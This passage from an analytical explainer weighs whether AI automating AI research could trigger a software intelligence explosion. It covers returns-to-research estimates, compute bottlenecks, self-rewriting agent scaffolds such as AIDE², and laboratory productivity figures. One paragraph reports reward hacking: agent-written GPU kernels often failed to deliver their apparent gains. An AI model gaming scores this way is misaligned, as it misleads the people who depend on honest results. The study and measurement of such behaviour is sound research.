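Here A is the level of the technology. In the simplest case, this is software efficiency, the useful work a program gets from a given amount of computing. R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as efficient.

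Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and replacing R by A gives:

growth rate of A = another constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves; otherwise, if λ is smaller, growth slows. With λ at 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 13% if β is 1 and raises it by 15% if β is 0.6.

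This condition is usually written as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, with a threshold of 1. When research and efficiency both grow steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. It plays the same role as k above. k equals r if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to 1% more research, and half of r if it leads to only 0.5% more.

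*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a simpler version. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doublings take six papers and then 18, they last three months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take three papers and then 4.5, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps speeding up. The threshold between these outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

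In general, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a month, this gives:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a gain of about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 months | 53 months |
| 0.9 | 2 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6 months |
| 3 | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

Yudkowsky was right that growth stays steady forever only if r is exactly 1. But an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.2 both give a thousandfold gain within about a year, and software that is already efficient may not be able to improve that much. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 may therefore matter less than how fast the first doubling is and how much improvement is possible.

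### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research on it has grown. Forethought collected these figures, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
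| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the likely range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms is the roughest. It divides their median improvement on large problems, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

For AI software as a whole, Forethought's best guess is an r of 1 to 4. This is higher than the image recognition figure because the historical data leave out some gains, such as better ways of using a trained model and abilities that earlier models lacked. Forethought thinks each of these might double r. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers gained computing power every year, which an AI working on fixed hardware wouldn't. These adjustments are educated guesses, and they affect the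 estimate of r about as much as the data do.

Head counts are also a weak measure of research effort. If the people who joined a field later were less productive than those already there, research effort grew more slowly than the head count, and the true r is higher. Most of the AI figures measure training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends more on how much compute a model needs to run, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips.

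Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with some estimates from training, this suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Other estimates he lists include 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

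The central estimates are mostly a little above 1, and nearly all the ranges include values below 1. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, which could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year based on Tadepalli's inputs.

### Does faster code count as more research?

In the model, research grows in proportion to software efficiency. This assumption is plausible for code that runs AI models. If agents do all the research and a new kernel lets the same chips run 10% more of them, research input rises by 10%, apart from duplicated work. A faster training kernel doesn't let the chips run more agents, but it can still help by making experiments cheaper or by letting the company train a better model for the same money.

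Running twice as many agents also doesn't help if a discovery depends on an idea that only a better agent could have. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible.

He therefore divides research into many tasks that all have to get done, some by AI and the rest by people. When AI takes over half of the tasks, people can spend twice as long on the others, but those tasks still limit the total. The table shows how much research the same number of people could produce if AI did its share instantly. The middle column assumes that more work on one task can't make up for less on another. The last column uses Tadepalli's main assumption, that it partly can.

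| Share of tasks that AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace each other | Limit under Tadepalli's main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 6x |
| 90% | 10x | 370x |
| 99% | 100x | 134,000x |

The middle column gives the limit set by Amdahl's law. Faster code brings research closer to the limit in a given row, but only new abilities can move it down to the next row. Efficiency gains alone therefore stall in Tadepalli's model, and new abilities alone also stall because they spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks.

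For growth to keep accelerating, efficiency and automation both have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures automation by how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking, and puts it on the same scale as r. He estimates 3.45 for automation, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both values were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency was the lower of the two values in 80% of the draws.

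If Tadepalli is right, AI systems are learning new research tasks quickly and efficiency is more likely to limit progress, which counts against the view that efficiency gains are unimportant. But he defines efficiency broadly, to include doing a familiar task better for the same money. The prices he uses also fall both when a company trains a better small model and when someone writes a faster kernel. Local optimisation has therefore supplied much less than the full 2.5-fold annual gain.

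Tadepalli's estimate for new abilities also rests on strong assumptions. It uses METR's time horizons, which measure the task length, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model fails half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it, and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as the 96 tasks in METR's test. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The first assumption would fail if AI could not do some short tasks because they need good judgement.

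### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Agents may produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them, as seems to have happened in Amazon's search for faster kernels.

The answer depends on how well thinking can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra thought can make up for a fixed number of chips, for instance through better-chosen experiments. If it is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that both inputs matter equally at the start:

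research = 1 / (0.5 / computing + 0.5 / thinking)

With both inputs at 1, research is also 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.82, and unlimited thinking raises it to 2. This is Amdahl's law again, where half of the work can't be sped up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, computing and labour are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

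They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest model, not computing power as such. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computing prices fell. Under this assumption, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

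Under the first result, an explosion is possible if r is above 1. Under the second, it is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too limited to show which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By the estimate mentioned earlier, experiments took about nine times as much computing as final training runs that year. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but they are very far apart. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments the same in every year, although the second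 model is supposed to be estimated from changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

Whatever the data show, if a company uses more efficient code to train larger models, its large experiments grow too. With a 1% saving, models and experiments of a given size take 1% less compute, but the company can still run only as many large experiments as before because each one is larger.

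Forethought lists several ways to save computing power on experiments. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also find more bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on prompts and scaffolds, which need little training. These methods are plausible, though small experiments mislead when the approach that does better at small scale does worse at large scale.

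Agents also run on the same chips as the experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

Training time could be another limit, because each new generation of AI has to finish training before it can help. If a run takes two months and better software makes training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion more than prevent one. But that holds only if companies keep accepting smaller improvements in exchange for faster training.

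### When AI can improve only some of the parts

The estimates of r describe what people achieved when they could change anything, including the network, the data, the training method and the kernels. A system that can improve only some of these would have a lower r. In the tally by Gundlach and colleagues, everything except the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling made up about 12% of the gain in efficiency. If a system could supply only that 12% for the same research effort, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.14. This is only an illustration, because the tally is very uncertain and leaves out kernels, but it shows why the historical r doesn't apply to a system limited to local changes.

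The feedback also weakens as the part of the process that AI can improve gets better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose the two parts cost the same at first. Making the improvable part 1% more efficient then improves the whole by about 0.5%. Once that part is ten times as efficient, it accounts for only an eleventh of the remaining cost, and another 1% improves the whole by 0.09%. A feedback loop that was strong enough to accelerate progress at the start may become too weak to do so, and progress slows after what the paper calls a growth spurt.

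Some parts, such as well-tuned kernels, also have little room for improvement. According to the paper, AI is likely to help most where results take few resources to check, as when agents optimise the code that runs a finished model, and less with new architectures, which take far more to check. If so, AI research could go through several spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can improve no longer matter much.

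This leads to the threshold view, on which partial self-improvement stalls until the system can improve enough of its own parts. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) looked for a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. All programs built by then were clearly below it. The best known was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s. It solved problems using rules of thumb, and it also had rules for changing its rules, which could even change themselves. Eurisko won a war-game championship, but it eventually ran out of improvements even though it could rewrite its own rules.

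Many researchers concluded from such failures that unlimited self-improvement is a fallacy. Hall disagreed, citing science as his main counterexample. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may hold on to a mistaken theory, but the scientific community as a whole seems able to keep learning. He concluded that AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before their improvements could build on each other without limit. He expected this requirement to slow any takeoff.

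Hall argues mostly by analogy, and he had no way to measure how close a program was to the threshold. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which now looks wrong. But his emphasis on a community fits the searches described earlier, in which many agents tried different ideas and built on each other's results.

In Tadepalli's model, growth can accelerate even though AI never takes over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. The threshold is therefore the rate at which that share shrinks rather than a fixed level of automation, and researchers can try to measure this rate while people are still doing much of the work.

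*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates how much AI must speed up AI research for progress to sustain itself. It measures models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If efficiency rises in proportion to research (r = 1), that takes about 15% more research. So progress can sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates from engineers' reported speedups that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising.

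This makes k about 0.6, so the feedback turns a 1% gain into about 2.5%. That is much more than the 1.12% from using a saving for experiments, because this loop also includes a better model's contribution to research.

The conclusion that k is below 1 depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper assumes they become three times as efficient each year. At 2.5 times a year, the lower of its estimates for the largest training runs, the threshold would be about 18%. At ten times a year, the highest estimate it lists, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the current 9% would already exceed it.

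## What self-improvement experiments have measured

The estimates of k and r come from years of research by whole companies. An agent rewriting its own code is a smaller loop, which researchers can measure more directly by keeping the old version and testing it against the new one.

If gains compound, an agent that rewrites itself should find further improvements faster than it did before. Suppose an agent spends $1,000 on a search that makes a training program 1% faster, and then rewrites itself. If the new version finds the same 1% for $800, starting from the same original program, the rewrite has made improvement cheaper. Both versions have to start from the same program because the next 1% is usually harder to find. They also need equal budgets, since an agent that can spend twice as much will find more anyway. And the program must have played no part in choosing the rewrite, or the new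 version may be better only on that program.

METR estimated what such improvements cost when people make them, using the NanoGPT speedrun, where 82 steps had made training a small language model 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR put each 1% improvement at about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, with most of the time going into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve a recent record, and they made only small contributions. If self-improvement compounds, each new generation of agents should spend less to gain the next 1%, as long as every generation starts from the same record.

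Fast progress alone is weak evidence of compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, which plays much the same role as k, and points out that progress can be rapid while this number is below 1. For example, a company that keeps buying chips can improve quickly without any feedback. The number can also be above 1 before anyone notices. If k is 1.1 and each round takes six months, a first gain of 1% grows to only about 1.5% in the round two years later, which would be hard to distinguish from other sources of progress.

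### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, from Sakana AI and others, tests its changes instead. It keeps the language model fixed, lets a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold, and stores the resulting agents in an archive from which it builds later versions.

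*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as using software engineering tasks as a proxy for the ability to self-improve, since an agent that programs better should also be better at reprogramming itself. That is plausible, but improving a research agent is a different job from fixing other people's software.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, some of whom also wrote *SpecBench*, built AIDE², a system that tests agents on AI research. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for three kinds of task: training models, solving contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. For each task, the agent has a fixed budget, can see a public score and submits one solution. AIDE² scores this solution on data the agent never saw, and averages the results into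 a grade.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the best one so far. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if the hidden grade rises. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so the choice of score mattered. The inner agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7, so any gain came from the scaffold.

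In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. The search started from a stripped-down version of an older agent, so about 60% of the gain only brought it to a level that people had already reached. In two repeats of the whole run, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

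The team then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest problems) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (training models) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

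The improvements clearly transferred, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. That benchmark has one task with three runs per agent, but both improved agents found the same kind of change in all three runs, while the other two found something comparable at most once. The table also shows that the gains slowed, with only the ALE-Bench score rising by more than the margin of error between steps 47 and 85.

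Most of the accepted changes concern how the agent searches and what it remembers. The starting agent always built on its best solution and put the whole history of its attempts into its main prompts. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as an aggressive rewrite and a simple, robust version, usually with a formula from the same family as the one in Amazon's coded tree search. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. When the budget is a sum of money, smaller prompts allow more attempts.

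The smaller prompts are close to a local optimisation, since they do much the same job for less money. The new search policy is a redesign, though of a small program and from known parts. One new rule penalises suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed their test runs, it had never changed which solution the agent picked. The researchers can't yet say which of the other changes matter.

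The final scaffold also helped models that the search had not used. On ALE-Bench, with $20 for each run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 in the starting scaffold. Part of the difference between the scaffolds comes from a fault in the starting one, whose prompts grew past the models' input limit and ended 48 runs early. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

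Reward hacking fell too, although nobody had selected for that directly. In 38 tests of GPU kernels inside training programs, the starting agent's kernels failed to deliver their apparent gains 55% of the time. The rate was 32% for the final agent and 39% for the production agent. The hidden grade may explain the drop, since agents score higher on it when their gains hold up on new data.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

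None of this shows compounding, because Weco's production agent stayed in the outer loop throughout the eight days. It built on each accepted rewrite, but no rewrite replaced it as the editor. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, five in the first half of the run and two in the second. This is roughly what one would expect if an editor that doesn't improve made the easiest changes first, though seven events are too few to establish a trend.

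Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" to find out whether the improved agent was also a better improver. They put the agent from step 47 in the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps to improve the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to tell whether that difference is real, and more would have been too expensive.

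The final grades may also be a poor measure. The main run started from a much weaker agent but ended at almost the same grade, 0.778. If a scaffold can get no more than roughly 0.78 out of Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks, fast and slow improvers will reach the same grade and differ only in how many steps they take.

The ignition test also did not compare the new agent with the stripped-down one it descends from, only with the one that Weco's engineers had built over two years. If the stripped-down agent would have done badly in the outer loop, the search did produce a better improver, about as good as the engineers' agent. Running the stripped-down agent in the outer loop as well would show how much of the new agent's ability as an improver came from the search.

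AIDE² counts as recursive self-improvement only under the loosest of the definitions that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found in use, in a note published by METR. Some people apply the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without people.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has made a bolder claim with less evidence. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the company said that M2.7 had spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's programming performance without human help. In each round it analysed failures, changed the code, tested the result, and kept or dropped the change. MiniMax reported a 30% gain on its internal tests, or about a quarter of a percent per round if compounded evenly over 100 rounds. The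 total doesn't show whether later rounds found more than earlier ones, and nobody outside the company can check how well the gain carries over to other tasks.

### Why a plateau does not reveal its cause

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) show in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a curve of improvements can flatten even if the system has not reached its limit. If a program passes 60% of its tests, all later gains together can add at most 40 percentage points, so the gains must eventually shrink, however good the agent is.

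They argue that an agent can escape diminishing returns only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing. This might happen without any change to the model. For example, an agent could write a script that tests patches in isolation, keep it, and then find fixes that it previously couldn't check. They assume that the model still limits the agent's performance in the end, but new tools could raise that performance for some time before it reaches the limit.

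In one experiment, a coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs from open-source projects. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 9.7 percentage points to 3.6 and then 3.3 over successive rounds. With a Claude Sonnet model, it fell from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9. But the agent stopped working on a program as soon as it passed, so each round had fewer and harder bugs left to fix, which alone could produce much of the decline.

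They then looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company and 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. In 70% of the AI-assisted sessions with several saved changes, later changes affected fewer lines than earlier ones. The human sessions showed the same pattern. Changes shrank by about 23% from one to the next with AI, and by about 14% without it. People usually write the bulk of a program first and polish it afterwards, so shrinking changes need not mean that an agent is running out of improvements. The number of changed lines is also a weak measure of progress, since a single line can fix the worst fault.

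These agents revised other programs, not themselves, so the results provide little evidence about self-improvement. To find out why the gains level off, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that compares four scaffolds using the same model. In the first, the agent would have no tools. In the second it could run tests, and in the third it could also search the code. In the fourth, it could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. If only the fourth agent kept solving new kinds of problem, that would be good evidence that a fixed set of tools causes the plateau.

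Weco's agent did better for the same money when its scaffold changed and its model stayed the same. But the old agent might have found the same solutions with a larger budget, so the new scaffold may have made them cheaper to find without making new ones possible.

A better model may also gain more from redesigning its own scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than processes fixed in advance when the model was strong, but worse when it was medium. If this holds generally, scaffold experiments with today's cheaper models will underestimate what the best ones could do.

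### What the laboratories report

A laboratory's loop is larger than Weco's, because its models help train their successors. Outsiders can't run a controlled test on it, so most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

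Claude can do a large share of the work without speeding up research by nearly as much. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and Claude takes over 80% of that without taking up any of their time, they save 24% of their time and work about 1.3 times as fast. Their speed would then stay at that higher level. For research to keep accelerating, Claude would have to keep taking over work that people still do.

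At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. The company also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because these were all moments when people had chosen badly, the figures are more useful for comparing the models with each other, and don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

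In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Automated search does best on tasks like this one, where a single number measures success.

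OpenAI's spending figures support the same conclusion. Willison describes a chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents at the company rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for speedrun contributors, $600 buys four hours of a person's time. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The higher spending suggests that the company finds agents more useful than it did in spring, but it isn't evidence of compounding, which requires better results for the same money.

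### From a fourfold speedup to k

The estimate that k is about 0.6 depends on the fourfold speedup figure from Anthropic's staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4). Progress would sustain itself at about 15% per point, and 9% is 0.6 of that.

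Other speedups over the same 16 points would give different results:

| Speedup from AI | Gain in research per point | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2% | 0.1 |
| 2x (high end of that survey) | 4% | 0.3 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.6 |
| 9.4x | 15% | 1 |

These figures are too high because they count a speedup of people's work as a speedup of all research, which also needs computing power. If people's work counts for a third of research, roughly salaries' share of training costs in one estimate, a fourfold speedup of that work makes research only about 1.6 times as productive. The gain is then 3% per point, and k falls to 0.2.

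Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the current figure would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. With both adjustments, it would be about 6%. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a k above 1 today, although it most naturally suggests that k is still below 1.

The paper also shows how to estimate the same quantity from a company's spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, each input's share of the budget shows how strongly research responds to it. For example, if running agents takes up 10% of the budget, running 10% more of them adds about 1% to research. Older estimates imply that improving the model by one point is worth as much as running roughly 15% to 30% more agents. For a one-point improvement to raise research by 15%, agents would then have to take up about half the budget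 under the higher estimate and all of it under the lower one.

No laboratory publishes this share. But OpenAI has said that coding agents' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold in six months, and since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. By this method, the loop was very weak at the start of 2026 and has become much stronger since, so a k based on historical averages may soon be out of date.

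Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call their calibration "very loose" in the note published by METR. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Friction in the loop

In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that the self-improvement loop will take off, mainly because he expects companies to lose more of the gain to friction as they add agents and computing power.

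One of his examples is post-training, the stage that turns a model which predicts text into a useful assistant. He attributes more than 90% of the difficulty to the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that improves one test score can easily miss that damage. Weco's agents transferred to unfamiliar tasks, which counts somewhat against his view that automatable research is too narrow, although each of those tasks had a single score to raise.

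Lambert also doubts that anyone can put thousands of agents to good use. A researcher can direct three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. He also argues that agents resemble one another, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found some support for this when they compared 30 agents built from two Claude models. More than half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 bugs, and every round had at least one bug on which every agent failed. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the agents make. Agents from different companies might fail on different bugs, but the researchers didn't test any.

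The limit on supervision looks weaker than it did when Lambert wrote. He expected AI managers to face the same limit as human managers, but in Amazon's kernel search a language model kept more than a thousand agents busy.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach and then has little left to do. This would explain why agents find large speedups in new code but only 2% or 3% in the speedrun. A better model is like a taller robot, so self-improvement could continue if new models bring further optimisations within reach faster than agents use them up.

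The strongest case that the loop is strengthening comes from Anthropic, which argues that ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic concludes that progress will still compound and accelerate even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems.

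The first part of this argument is convincing, but Amdahl's law limits the conclusion. If choosing problems is 5% of the work, the speedup can't pass 20x until Claude takes over some of that 5%. The argument for compounding therefore depends on whether Claude's judgement keeps improving. The rise from 51% to 64% on researchers' detours is early evidence that it might.

The 15% threshold leaves out another feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that companies spend on more chips and data. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this loop could accelerate progress even where better algorithms alone would not, and would relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments. It is also slower, because companies have to build data centres, which people can block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months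 of 2026.

According to the paper, an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Agents might rapidly get better at mathematics, optimising algorithms and other work that a computer can check, but improve much more slowly at messier tasks. Faster training code would then help produce agents that write still faster training code, and this loop could pass a test for compounding that used only tasks a computer can check. To find out whether the loop was also making AI more capable in general, researchers would have to test each generation on work that can't be scored automatically.
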